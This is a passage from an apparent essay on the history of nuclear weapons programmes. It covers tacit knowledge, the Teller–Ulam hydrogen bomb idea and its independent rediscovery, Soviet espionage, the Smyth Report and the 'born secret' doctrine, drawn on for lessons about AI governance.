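Both the Soviets and the British set out to copy the American bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, requested 70 people, and officials asked why he needed so many. He ended up with many times that number and later said that his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory. In 1944 the British government had planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, including those working on reactors. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people,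 not counting industrial workers, with over 1,000 on the weapon alone.

Pakistan apparently had an even better start. American officials have said that China gave it the detailed design of a tested bomb, but the Pakistanis reportedly took several years to master it. One official said that having the design was like having a cookbook, which does not mean you can bake the cake.

### Objections to the tacit knowledge argument

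The dates in the table are limited evidence of how long it takes to design a bomb. Each country also had to produce its own fissile material, so nobody can tell from the dates how long the design alone would have taken. The countries also differed in urgency and resources. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge these problems and decline to estimate the design time in months or years.

The first test of every country they examined seems to have succeeded, which is more awkward for their argument. If success depended on skills that only experienced designers could pass on, some of the newcomers should have failed. The best-known failures happened at Livermore, whose designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two bombs, in 1953, fizzled, and one left its test tower standing. Dennis presents this as a sign of how little documents convey, but he and MacKenzie both add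 that Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos and tried something new. China had far less help, and its first test succeeded. Livermore's failures may instead show that new designs are risky even for people with good documents.

The designers' testimony has problems too. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that only practice keeps their judgement sharp supported their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban also believed in tacit knowledge. But nearly all the designers they interviewed had worked on advanced weapons designed close to the limits of what would function. Basic designs tolerate more error and may need much less judgement. Some of what the early programmes lacked may also have been ordinary explicit knowledge of metallurgy or engineering, which physicists would not have had but might have found in a library.

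Equipment that anyone can buy can also take the place of skill. Dennis describes a common method of copying DNA that once worked only for technicians with "golden hands" and is now done by a machine. Similarly, a modern bomb programme can buy computers and precision tools that the first programmes had to build or do without. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat Iraq as a test of how much this helps. Iraq had ample money and a large technical workforce, and it made many successful purchases from Western companies, but by its defeat in 1991 it had solved neither the production of fissile material nor the design of a weapon. Because Iraq failed at both, we can't tell from its case which was harder.

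Mackenzie and Spinardi concede in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. This limits what uninvention could achieve, because a state that broke a disarmament agreement might be content with a crude bomb and would know from the start that a bomb was possible. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* contrasts Jonathan Schell's view that nobody can erase the knowledge from the world with Christopher Ford's reply that a former nuclear power may find it very hard to relearn design after a long absence. Both can be right, because Schell is talking about published knowledge and Ford about trained people.

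In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex. Unmaking also involves the complex's materials, its institutions and the meaning that a country attaches to the bomb.

### How far published physics takes a new programme

The Nth Country Experiment is compatible with the tacit knowledge argument. Livermore showed that two or three very good physicists could produce a credible fission design in under three years using open publications and a computer. Britain, however, needed over a thousand people to turn a design it already understood into a bomb. Published physics can therefore take a new programme as far as a sound design on paper, but it does not supply fissile material, and it gives only part of the practical skill needed to make the parts and be confident that they will work together.

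For a state with good engineers, lacking that skill seems to mean delay and expense. Dennis similarly judges that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop. The American estimates for Iran also treat weapon design as a matter of time. Small groups are in a weaker position. Selden, who went on to a career in weapons design, thought terrorists could build a bomb only if they were technically skilled and had a lot of resources.

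Delay still helps governments that want to prevent a bomb, because it gives them time to notice the work and respond. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out that American intelligence followed even South Africa's small, covert programme in reasonable detail.

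## The Teller–Ulam design: a hydrogen bomb that waited for an idea

By the end of 1945 the United States had fissile material, working fission bombs and the only experienced bomb designers in the world, but it could not build a hydrogen bomb, mainly because it lacked a workable design until early 1951. Fusion fuel was a lesser problem. Mark Chadwick (2026) writes in *The spark of the Super* that it was easier to obtain than fissile material, although producing it in usable form took new industrial capacity. A hydrogen bomb still needs a fission bomb to set it off, so no country could skip the costly plants that make fissile material, but for a country that already had them, the main obstacle was knowing how to design the bomb.

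### The classical Super

Enrico Fermi suggested the basic idea to Edward Teller in September 1941, as they walked across the Columbia University campus. Invention & Technology's *What Edward Teller Did* recounts Fermi's suggestion that an atomic bomb, which then existed only in theory, might heat deuterium, a heavy isotope of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused as nuclei do inside the sun. Teller was fascinated. At a 1942 meeting in Berkeley called to discuss the fission bomb, he steered the discussion towards what he called the "Super". He kept working on it at Los Alamos during the war and neglected the tasks the laboratory had given him.

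The version that Teller favoured until 1950 later became known as the "classical Super". Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, describe it using a once top-secret history that the physicist Hans Bethe wrote for American officials in 1952. A fission bomb would heat part of a body of liquid deuterium until it ignited. The burning would then spread through the rest by itself and release at least as much energy as a thousand fission bombs. The design would fail if the fuel did not ignite or if the burning died out before it had spread.

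In April 1946 Teller chaired a secret conference at Los Alamos that judged the Super feasible, though some attendees disagreed. Progress then slowed. About 5,500 of the laboratory's 7,100 scientists and related staff left after the war, and those who stayed had to do most calculations by hand or on very early computers.

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, revived the project. The US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme, partly on technical grounds. President Truman overruled them in January 1950 and ordered an all-out effort six weeks later, before anyone had carefully checked whether the design would work.

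The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett soon did part of that check, separately from the main theoretical effort. Teller's group planned to help the deuterium ignite by adding tritium, a hydrogen isotope that fuses at a lower temperature. Tritium hardly occurs in nature, and making it in a reactor means forgoing many times its weight in plutonium. Ulam and Everett found that the Super would need far more tritium than Teller had assumed, so the United States would have to give up a number of ordinary atomic bombs for each one it built.

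Fermi and Ulam then asked whether the fusion reaction would spread through the fuel once ignited. They concluded that it probably would not, because heat would escape from the fuel faster than the reactions could replace it. James Tuck's measurements the following year made this seem even less likely to work. Bethe wrote in 1952 that, barring surprises, the work of 1950 had shown every important point of the 1946 programme to be wrong.

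These calculations were not a proof. Bethe himself called the work of Fermi and Ulam "not definitive". Hirsch and Mathews understood that a much more detailed computer calculation, many years later, had found it marginally possible for burning to spread, but that the problem of ignition remained unsolved.

The calculations could also have come sooner. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the necessary data had been available earlier. Richard Garwin, who designed the experiment behind Tuck's measurements, thought the measurements could have been made earlier too, and suspected that some people, "maybe Teller", were happier with optimistic figures than with facts. In 1954 Bethe had excused the errors of 1946 because there were no adequate computers, but he still faulted Teller for leading the country into the programme on calculations that Teller must have known were incomplete. Like the Germans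 with their wrong figure for graphite, the Americans relied on a mistake for years because nobody checked it thoroughly enough.

### The breakthrough of 1951

In early 1951, most likely in February, Ulam brought Teller a different idea. He had been thinking about how to make fission bombs more efficient, and he proposed using the explosion of one bomb to compress a second device. The same method could compress fusion fuel much harder than chemical explosives could. Teller suggested using the fission bomb's radiation for the compression instead of its shock wave. They described both versions in a joint report dated 9 March 1951. In April, Teller and a younger colleague, Frederic de Hoffmann, worked out the theory of how such a bomb would gain and lose energy.

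The US Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* states the principle in one sentence. The bomb contains the radiation from a fission explosive and uses it "to transfer energy to compress and ignite a physically separate component" that holds the fusion fuel. The department released this in 1979, the year it went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the subject. A note adds that any elaboration is classified.

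The idea behind the new design removed the need for large amounts of tritium, which was scarce, much as the improved centrifuge later removed the need for enormous enrichment plants.

Kenneth Ford was a 24-year-old junior physicist at Los Alamos who saw Teller and Ulam every day. In *Building the H-Bomb*, he recalls that their idea brought "a new sense of cheer", though nobody held a party. The designers kept exploring several earlier schemes while they calculated the consequences of the new one. The more they calculated, the better it looked, and within three months the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers had endorsed it as the route to follow. Oppenheimer, who had opposed the crash programme, called the idea "technically sweet".

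The first test, a shot called George, followed in May 1951 and used a large fission bomb to burn a small quantity of fusion fuel. Los Alamos had planned George before Ulam and Teller's conversation, but its design happened to carry energy to the fuel by radiation, so it gave early support to a principle its planners had not had in mind. The full test, Mike, took place in the Pacific on 1 November 1952, about 20 months after the joint report. It released more than ten megatons, over 450 times the energy of the Nagasaki bomb. Mike was useless as a weapon because it needed a refrigeration plant to keep its fuel liquid. The United States first tested a deployable version in 1954.

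Building Mike in those 20 months took more than the idea. Chadwick gives most of the credit for building it on time to Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, and to Marshall Holloway, who led the engineering. The designers could run few intermediate experiments. Ford's group at Princeton calculated how the fuel would burn, partly on a computer in Washington that was among the best of its day and could store five kilobytes.

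### Luck or neglect

Participants disagreed from the start about why the idea took so long. In his 1952 history, Bethe attributed the new design to "a series of accidents". The planners of the George test had chosen radiation to carry the energy over two other possible mechanisms. Ulam had his invention at just the right time, and Teller then extended it ingeniously. Bethe wrote that none of these steps was an obvious development that any thorough investigation would have reached. He thought the logical steps were Ulam and Fermi's calculations, which would have led nearly every scientist to give up.

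Teller replied in August 1952 that the United States had pursued the hydrogen bomb much too slowly for seven years, and too narrowly even after Truman's order. The National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program* (2015) presents both documents with Ford's comments. If Bethe was right, more money before 1950 would not reliably have led to the idea, but in Teller's view most of the delay came from neglect.

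Neither Bethe nor Teller was neutral. Bethe wanted to show that Los Alamos had not delayed the work, and Teller had just moved to the rival laboratory at Livermore, which the government had created at his urging. The timing somewhat favours Teller, because the idea came about a year after the president made the work a priority. But Ulam reached it through work on fission bombs rather than the main effort on the Super, which is the kind of accident Bethe meant.

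The crash programme may have helped mostly by showing that the classical Super was unpromising. Before 1951, according to Ford, the team accepted Teller's argument that compressing the fuel would bring no advantage. That argument rested on an assumption from the classical Super, and few people had reason to question it until the calculations of 1950 cast doubt on the design. More money in 1946 might have paid for those calculations sooner, and so led to the Teller–Ulam idea earlier, even though nobody was looking for it.

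### Who had the idea

The least disputed account credits Ulam with proposing to compress the fuel using a separate fission explosion, and Teller with proposing to use radiation to do it. The report's subtitle, "Hydrodynamic Lenses and Radiation Mirrors", refers to both methods. *Soviet Atomic Test Accelerates U.S. Efforts* quotes Ulam calling Teller's version "perhaps more convenient and general". Chadwick points out that the division of credit also depends on whether one counts the theory Teller later worked out with de Hoffmann.

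Teller's account changed over the years. In 1955 he published a generous article in *Science*, "The Work of Many People". In *The Legacy of Hiroshima* (1962), he claimed the idea as his alone. In 1979, when he was very ill and unsure whether he would survive, he recorded a statement that he had known the solution before 15 January 1951, probably in December 1950. In 1998, as the American Physical Society notes, he wrote of "having invented such a terrible thing as the hydrogen bomb". In his 2001 memoirs he dismissed Ulam's suggestion as "far from original" and described the 1955 article as a white lie. He also refused to sign the patent application, which would have named Ulam as co-inventor.

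Ulam's account also changed, though less. Chadwick considers Ulam's autobiography balanced, but colleagues remembered lunches at which Ulam implied that Teller had done very little. In a 1962 letter to Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Ulam dated his idea to early January 1951, but Ford thinks it was almost certainly February.

Bethe tended to credit Teller. In 1954 he spoke of Teller's "stroke of genius", and in 1997 he said Teller had made the crucial invention in 1951. Yet his 1952 history lists Ulam's contribution as one of the necessary steps, and he once joked that Ulam was the father of the bomb, because he provided the seed, and Teller the mother, because he stayed with the child. Garwin gave Ulam credit "for provoking Teller to do a real calculation", after which Teller thought of something that Garwin believed everyone should have known.

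Ford liked both men and declines to side with either, but he doubts Teller's claims to have had the idea in December or by 1 February. Those dates fit badly with Teller's own account of the conversation with Ulam, which Teller describes as the first time he did not object to compression. Ford also remembers no breakthrough at Los Alamos before late February, and it would have been out of character for Teller to keep one to himself for two months during a crash programme that was going badly.

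Chadwick collected the opinions of scientists who took part and converted them into percentages of credit. The average is 64% for Teller and 36% for Ulam, give or take 30 points. Two of Teller's former doctoral students gave him all the credit, while Bengt Carlson, another Los Alamos scientist, gave it all to Ulam. Chadwick concedes in a footnote that no professional historian would be foolish enough to put such opinions into percentages. The spread is more informative than the average, because people who worked in the same building and knew both men disagreed, and many seem to have judged by how much they liked Teller. *The Teller–Ulam Innovation at 75*, the longer journal version of Chadwick's survey, suggests naming the idea after Teller, Ulam, Fermi, de Hoffmann and the physicist Emil Konopinski.

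The documents settle part of the dispute. Both men's names are on the report of March 1951, which covers both ways of compressing the fuel, and Teller's further work with de Hoffmann came later. The joint report remains classified. The public version is mostly blank, and the government has also removed passages from Bethe's history. Full release might show how the two men described their contributions before they fell out, but not who said what in an unrecorded conversation or whether Teller had privately had the idea weeks earlier.

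The quarrel also bears on how long the idea could have gone undiscovered. Teller maintained that various people had suggested compression before Ulam. More recently, Jonathan Katz found some of the ideas in an earlier paper by Konopinski. If several people were already that close, somebody at Los Alamos would probably have found the idea within a few years even if Ulam had never gone to see Teller. Bethe's account of the discovery as a series of accidents implies a much longer wait. The hydrogen bomb programs of other countries are better evidence on this question than the participants' memories.

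### Five countries, one design

Four more countries reached the same design by 1968. The test dates are firm, but it is less certain when the idea arose, because the evidence is largely participants' recollections and people tend to recognise the decisive moment only afterwards.

| Country | First fission test | Idea | First successful test of the design | From idea to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
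| United States | July 1945 | February to March 1951 | November 1952 | about 20 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | early 1954 | November 1955 | under 2 years |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | by April 1956 | November 1957 | about 19 months |
| China | October 1964 | late 1965 | December 1966, at reduced power; June 1967, at full power | about 1 year; about 18 months |
| France | February 1960 | April 1967 | August 1968 | about 16 months |

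The last column varies surprisingly little. Each of the five countries needed between one and two years to turn the idea into an explosion, even though they differed greatly in wealth, programme size and the computers they had. The time from the first fission bomb to the first hydrogen bomb varied much more, from 32 months in China to eight and a half years in France. Most of that difference arose before each country had the idea, but it also reflects when each government decided that it wanted a hydrogen bomb.

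The Soviet Union also pursued a different design first. In 1948 Andrei Sakharov thought of a bomb with alternating layers of fission and fusion fuel, which he called the layer cake. Teller had proposed much the same design in 1946 and named it the alarm clock. The Americans calculated that it was not worth building, but the Soviets built one and tested it in August 1953. It was about 20 times as powerful as their first atomic bomb, but they calculated that the design could not yield much more than one megaton. In late 1953 Viktor Davidenko proposed keeping the fission and fusion parts separate, and early the next year Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich worked out how radiation could compress the fusion fuel.

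Britain decided to build a hydrogen bomb in July 1954. Lord Cherwell, the government's scientific adviser, reported that "we think we know how to make an H-bomb". William Penney, who would have to make it, was less confident. His designers first considered a three-stage bomb but had settled on two stages by April 1956. Their first attempt, in May 1957, fell short, but they succeeded that November.

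Much less is public about China and France. Chinese accounts credit a group under the physicist Yu Min. French participants credit Michel Carayol, whose proposal attracted little interest at first.

### How the later countries got there

Klaus Fuchs, the spy who had described the American fission bomb, attended the 1946 conference on the Super but left Los Alamos that June, almost five years before the breakthrough. Espionage was the popular explanation for the Soviet success, but Bethe argued that a Soviet programme based on what Fuchs knew would have failed in the same way as the American one. Hirsch and Mathews call those secrets "worse than worthless".

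That claim is probably too strong. In May 1946 Fuchs and John von Neumann filed a secret patent for another way to ignite the Super, and the George test of 1951 drew on it. Fuchs therefore knew of something closer to the eventual answer than the classical Super. The National Security Archive notes that an account of the invention came out only in 2008, long after Hirsch and Mathews wrote. Even if the invention reached Moscow, the Soviets did not arrive at the full idea until 1954. The Americans also had the patent for almost five years without seeing where it led.

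Hirsch and Mathews favour another explanation, that Soviet scientists learned from the debris of the Mike test. Atmospheric tests scatter debris around the world, and a skilled laboratory can tell from it that the fusion fuel was strongly compressed. Bethe called this compression the "key to the whole business". He thought Soviet scientists had probably learned of it from Mike, and that the three years between Mike and the Soviet test of 1955 were about what they would have needed, though he said he could not prove it. Herbert York, a former director of Livermore, also thought debris from Mike might well have helped the Soviets.

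Russian accounts contradict them. Yuli Khariton, the Soviet design chief, later said that Soviet fallout analysis was too poor at the time to produce useful results, and that knowing the degree of compression would not have revealed the design. Sakharov recalled that he and Davidenko collected samples after Mike, but that a chemist poured the concentrate down the drain by mistake. Khariton and Sakharov both had an interest in claiming the invention for their own side, but the timing supports their accounts. In August 1953, nine months after Mike, the Soviets were still testing the layer cake, and Davidenko's proposal came months after that. If they had learned from the debris in 1952 that strong compression was the key, they would probably have changed course sooner.

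Debris did help Britain, which received samples of it from the United States after Soviet tests. British scientists told Bethe in 1960 that they had discovered the secret of compression this way, but the history of their programme suggests that debris played a smaller role. Penney had apparently proposed separate stages and compression by radiation before the Soviet test of November 1955. Analysis of that test then showed his team that the Soviet bomb had two stages, when they still expected to need three. This would have saved them work, but it confirmed and simplified an idea they already had.

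The American samples were also a limited hint from an ally. The United States shared designs only in 1958, after Britain had shown that it could do without them. France apparently received a more direct hint. French participants recalled that in the autumn of 1967 William Cook, who had been Penney's deputy, let them know through a diplomatic channel that Carayol's approach was the right one. By these accounts, the French already had the idea but were divided over which approach to trust, and Cook's hint saved them from testing the wrong ones.

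Fresh fallout is unlikely to explain how China developed a hydrogen bomb so quickly, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had moved their tests underground by the time China first tested an atomic bomb in 1964. Bethe called China's speed "a puzzle to which I have no solution".

After Mike, all four later countries knew what the Americans of 1950 had not known, that a bomb of this size was possible and that there was another design to look for besides the classical Super. Sakharov wrote that the power of an American test in 1954 convinced him that the American design was much better than his. He inferred that the Americans must have used a separate fission bomb to compress the fuel. On this account he needed no secret data, because the size of the explosion was public knowledge. The dates do not fit perfectly, since Davidenko had proposed separation before that test, but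 the world already knew from Mike that a yield well beyond anything the layer cake could reach was possible.

France and China knew this equally well, so it cannot explain why France took three times as long as China to get from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb. The difference probably had more to do with priorities and with how well each laboratory recognised a good idea when it had one. Chinese physicists began theoretical work on a hydrogen bomb before their country's first fission test, while France gave priority to fission weapons for much of the 1960s.

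The best general explanation seems to be independent discovery, helped by the knowledge that an answer existed. Chadwick, who has spent his career inside the American weapons programme, also describes the Soviet and British work as independent. The layer cake and the alarm clock show that separate teams kept arriving at the same ideas, including wrong turns. Bethe wrote in 1952 that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a course similar to the American one, but by early 1954 it had done so.

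### How long a missing idea holds back a capable rival

Once a government was trying hard and knew that success was possible, it took one to two years to find the idea. The Soviets needed a little over a year after the Mike test, and the British a little under two years after their government's decision. The Chinese needed about a year after their first fission test, though they had started thinking about the problem earlier. France took seven years after its first fission test, but it is hard to say how much of that time was due to not having the idea. The United States, which had no proof that any design would work, took about a year from Truman's order but nine years from the first studies.

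This delay is no longer than the one caused by having to obtain fissile material. Every country in the table had spent years and a lot of money on plants and reactors before lacking the idea became its main problem. But once the Soviet Union had thought of radiation compression, nobody could take the idea away.

The length of the wait is also less predictable than the time it takes to build a plant. The American crash programme could easily have ended in 1951 having proved only that the Super did not work. The table has only five cases, all of them successes, so it cannot show how long the longest wait might be. Some programme may have looked for the idea and failed to find it, and the table would not include it. India announced in 1998 that it had tested a hydrogen bomb, and North Korea made the same claim in 2016 and 2017, but outside experts dispute India's claim and doubt North Korea's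 2016 claim. Too little is public to say whether either country, or Israel, has a weapon of this design.

All five countries also had first-rate physicists and years of experience with fission weapons, so their cases provide little evidence of how long lacking the idea would have delayed a weaker programme. They also give little reason to hope that one strong AI laboratory could keep a method from another for long.

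Some American officials wanted to withhold the proof that a hydrogen bomb was possible. Vannevar Bush urged the secretary of state to postpone Mike and first seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither side would test such a weapon. He argued that each side could detect a violation, because nobody could hide an explosion that large. York thought the Soviet hydrogen bomb would very probably have come much later without the American test. But the Soviets were already working on the layer cake, and might have found its limits and looked for a better design on their own. Because the United States went ahead with Mike on schedule, nobody can say how long they would have taken without the test.

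## How nuclear secrecy worked, and what it failed to keep

Postponing the Mike test would have kept information from the Soviet Union by not producing it. Usually the information already existed, and keeping it secret meant controlling who could publish, read or discuss it. The first person to try this was a physicist with no official authority, who asked his colleagues to stay silent.

### Szilard's campaign

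Leo Szilard had treated the chain reaction as a military secret since 1933 and transferred his patent application for it to the British Navy so that nobody would publish it. When he heard about fission in January 1939, he expected other physicists to think of a chain reaction soon. He planned to ask Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, but Ord recounts that a bad cold delayed him. By the time he recovered, both men had already thought of a chain reaction.

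Szilard stopped Fermi from publishing, though he had to keep arguing with him. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and published two articles in *Nature*, on 18 March and 22 April 1939. In the second, they reported measuring enough neutrons from fission to sustain a chain reaction. On 29 April *The New York Times* ran an article about the possibility of large fission explosions. German officials held a secret meeting on fission that same day, and the war office began a secret project immediately afterwards. Voluntary silence works only if everyone who has the result agrees to it, so one team's refusal was enough to defeat it.

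Szilard had more success suppressing results that fewer people had. He persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite was a suitable moderator, so German physicists did not learn from him that their own figure for graphite was wrong. But the correct figure appeared in a Soviet article in 1940, so this secrecy also depended on luck. Szilard also persuaded the physicist Louis Turner not to publish an article that proposed a plutonium bomb.

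Turner's silence had little effect on Germany, the country Szilard feared, because German physicists worked out the plutonium bomb for themselves in July 1940. It may have mattered more for the Soviet Union, where nobody seems to have thought of using plutonium until spies reported it in 1943. But Soviet physicists might have overlooked Turner's article even if he had published it. In 1940 an American team published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and other scientists protested at the breach of secrecy. Soviet physicists took no notice of that paper for three years, until they went back to it after the spies' reports.

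Fermi and Joliot-Curie wanted credit for their discoveries, which gave them a personal reason to resist secrecy. Niels Bohr opposed it because he believed that science had to be completely open and stand above national disputes.

The US government eventually took over from Szilard and systematically prevented the publication of important atomic results. According to Ord, the Soviets realised in 1940 that the United States must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from the journals. They overestimated the American effort, which was still small and badly run. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided giving the Soviets this clue. The scientists could perhaps have kept publishing harmless papers, but writing them would have taken time from the secret work.

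### Compartments

After the Army took over the project, General Leslie Groves enforced strict compartmentalisation, under which people learned only what they needed for their own jobs. This formal system quickly replaced the scientists' self-censorship, according to Wilson (2021) in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data: The History of Nuclear Secrecy in the United States* (2021). Many physicists at Los Alamos disliked compartmentalisation, which they considered contrary to scientific ideals, as Harris (2021) notes in *How nuclear information has been hidden*.

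Compartments kept the public and most of the project's own workers from knowing what the plants were for. Germany and Japan also seem to have learned little. Records of their spying are scarce, so it is hard to tell whether the compartments stopped their spies or the two countries hardly tried.

President Roosevelt also restricted nuclear policy to a small committee of senior officials, and Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to discuss it or suggest ideas. Ord considers excluding the scientists a large mistake, because they did much of the most perceptive thinking about the bomb's consequences, while the politicians spent very little time on it.

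The compartments failed to keep the Manhattan Project's secrets from the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of the project's spies, attributes this to several weaknesses. Responsibility for catching spies was split among multiple agencies. The project needed scarce talent during a world war, so it could not be choosy about whom it hired. Its leaders also cared more about avoiding scrutiny by American politicians than about preventing espionage.

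The Soviets were more relaxed about secrecy in their own programme, perhaps because they were behind and had less to lose. When the physicist Anatoli Alexandrov got lost on his first visit to their Moscow laboratory, he asked some children for directions, and one told him it was over the fence, "where they're making the atomic bomb".

### What Soviet spies obtained

Spies supplied about 10,000 typewritten pages on the bomb, according to a post-war Soviet estimate. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, noted that the latest batch he had reviewed came to about 3,000 pages. Ord lists the most important pieces of information but is unsure who supplied some of them.

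| Date | Source | Information |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | John Cairncross, a British official | Summary of the British report on a uranium bomb |
| Early 1942 | Several | The United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb |
| March 1943 | Possibly Klaus Fuchs | Reactors could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb |
| February 1945 | Possibly Donald Maclean, a British diplomat | The United States and Britain were buying up the world's uranium |
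| March 1945 | Unknown | Implosion could be a useful technique |
| September 1945 | David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos | Parts of the implosion bomb |
| October 1945 | Fuchs | Very detailed description of the implosion bomb |

The first item reached Moscow at about the same time as American scientists learned what was in the British report, or perhaps slightly earlier because of the delay in Washington.

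The Soviets received the implosion design from two spies. One was Fuchs, and the other was apparently Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos who, according to Ord, also passed on a detailed description. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* explains that the second copy was valuable because a single report might have been a trap set by American intelligence, and the leaders of the Soviet programme had reason to think they would be executed if their first test failed. Two matching reports gave them the confidence to copy the design.

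The stolen design also weakened the Western attempt to control materials. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Separating enough uranium-235 for the simpler gun-type bomb from the Soviets' poorer ore would have been slow and expensive. The Soviets could still use that ore to make plutonium in a reactor, but a plutonium bomb needed implosion, the hardest part of the American design work. Spies had given them the implosion design.

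Most of the spies acted from conviction. Soviet recruiters rarely offered physicists money, and found that appeals to the good of the world worked better. Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. He argued that the Soviet Union should know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. The Soviet Union was then an American ally, and its agents sent stolen papers home through the same airfield as official American aid. Compartments limit what a curious employee can find out, but they offer little protection against a trusted scientist whose work requires him to know the design. British and American investigators did not identify Fuchs from decoded Soviet cables until 1949, the year of the first Soviet test.

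### How much time the spies saved

Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Richard Rhodes puts the figure at two, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 and might otherwise not have learned about it until August 1945. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without spies within a few years, but that even a small gain may have mattered strategically.

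Rhodes's estimate may be somewhat high, because the Soviets could not act on all of this information right away. In 1943 they had only a couple of tonnes of uranium, and a graphite reactor needed about 50. Kurchatov said that uranium captured in Germany at the end of the war let them start their first plutonium reactor about a year earlier. If they were already waiting for uranium, learning about plutonium two years early saved them less time than that.

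The Soviet scientists also could not simply follow the stolen papers. Wellerstein, interviewed by D'Agostino (2021) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, says they used Fuchs's data to coordinate their own investigations, to check their results and as a goal to reach. This fits Yuli Khariton's statement that his team had to repeat the American calculations and experiments.

### The Smyth Report

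On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a book on how it had made the bomb. Groves had commissioned it from Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, and it became known as the Smyth Report.

Groves had several reasons to release so much. Some of those involved believed that citizens of a democracy ought to know about something so important. Officials also expected the Soviets to find out most of the contents fairly easily. Tens of thousands of people were about to leave the project, and reporters were looking for stories. With a single official account, former employees could discuss anything in the book, and the government could prosecute them if they revealed the important secrets Groves had kept out of it.

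Smyth described how the project had separated isotopes, built reactors and made plutonium, but he did not mention implosion. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012) quotes a February 1945 letter in which Smyth told Robert Oppenheimer that he had originally meant to include numerical values in his draft on the laboratory but had left nearly all of them out. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls the book "brilliantly misleading" because it deals almost entirely with physics and largely leaves out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering that had been the real challenge.

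If he meant to mislead the Soviets, it did not work well. They translated the book and, according to the historian Michael Gordin, used it as a general guide to separating isotopes, a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for the thousands of engineers and workers they drafted into the programme. Ord thinks it was of relatively little use to them, since their spies had already told them much of what it contained. Gordin and Ord can both be right, because Kurchatov and his senior staff learned little from the book but could hardly train thousands of engineers with stolen documents, and the book was already public.

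American officials disagreed about which information was dangerous. Groves worried most about advanced technical details. His critics thought a rival would save more time by knowing the general outline, including which methods had worked. Gordin considers the critics "more right than wrong". Several wartime programmes lost years by pursuing the wrong approach or neglecting the right one, which supports the critics' view. A good engineer can work out a missing number but cannot know in advance which of several expensive methods will succeed.

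An attempt to withdraw one detail drew Soviet attention to it. Some products of fission interfere with the chain reaction in a reactor, an effect called poisoning. In the first release, of about 1,000 copies, Smyth had written that an unforeseen effect of this kind very nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. Somebody removed the sentence before Princeton University Press published its edition in September. The Soviets compared the two versions sentence by sentence, noticed the omission and concluded that poisoning was important. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed that their Russian translation mostly followed the later edition but included the missing sentence.

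### Restricted Data and information that is "born secret"

After the war, Congress had to decide what would replace the Army's secrecy rules. Many of the scientists who had run the wartime system considered its harshest restrictions temporary. According to Wilson, Oppenheimer wanted to control nuclear materials more than written knowledge.

The first version of the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was fairly liberal about research. In early 1946, while a congressional committee was working on the bill, Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Alarmed legislators made the bill stricter, and a section called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". Wilson reports that the new legal category of Restricted Data might never have existed without the leak. Wellerstein thinks that only about three people wrote the clause that created the category.

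The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (which includes fissile material), and the use of that material to produce energy. Data stay in this category until the government removes them.

Most government secrets become secret when an official decides they are sensitive and classifies them. Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a secret document. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret" or "born classified". Livermore kept the young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment away from secret information, but it had to give them security clearances because the law would treat any bomb they designed as secret.

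The category withheld information from allies, including Britain, as well as enemies. It also made ordinary research risky, because officials seldom declassified anything in the early years and scientists often could not tell what they were free to publish.

President Dwight Eisenhower partly changed course in December 1953, when he offered to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act the following year and let officials declassify whole categories of information at once. Officials tried to separate "safe" knowledge about research and nuclear power from "dangerous" knowledge about weapons, but the distinction was hard to maintain because much of the same science serves both purposes.

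The trouble grew worse from the 1960s onward, when companies hoped to make money from centrifuges and laser fusion. Private research in both fields overlapped with some of the most closely guarded weapons secrets. As a compromise, officials let researchers work openly on new methods of separating isotopes until a method showed a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of material, at which point it became secret. A method could therefore become secret after its inventors had already discussed it in public.

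### The idea of a single secret

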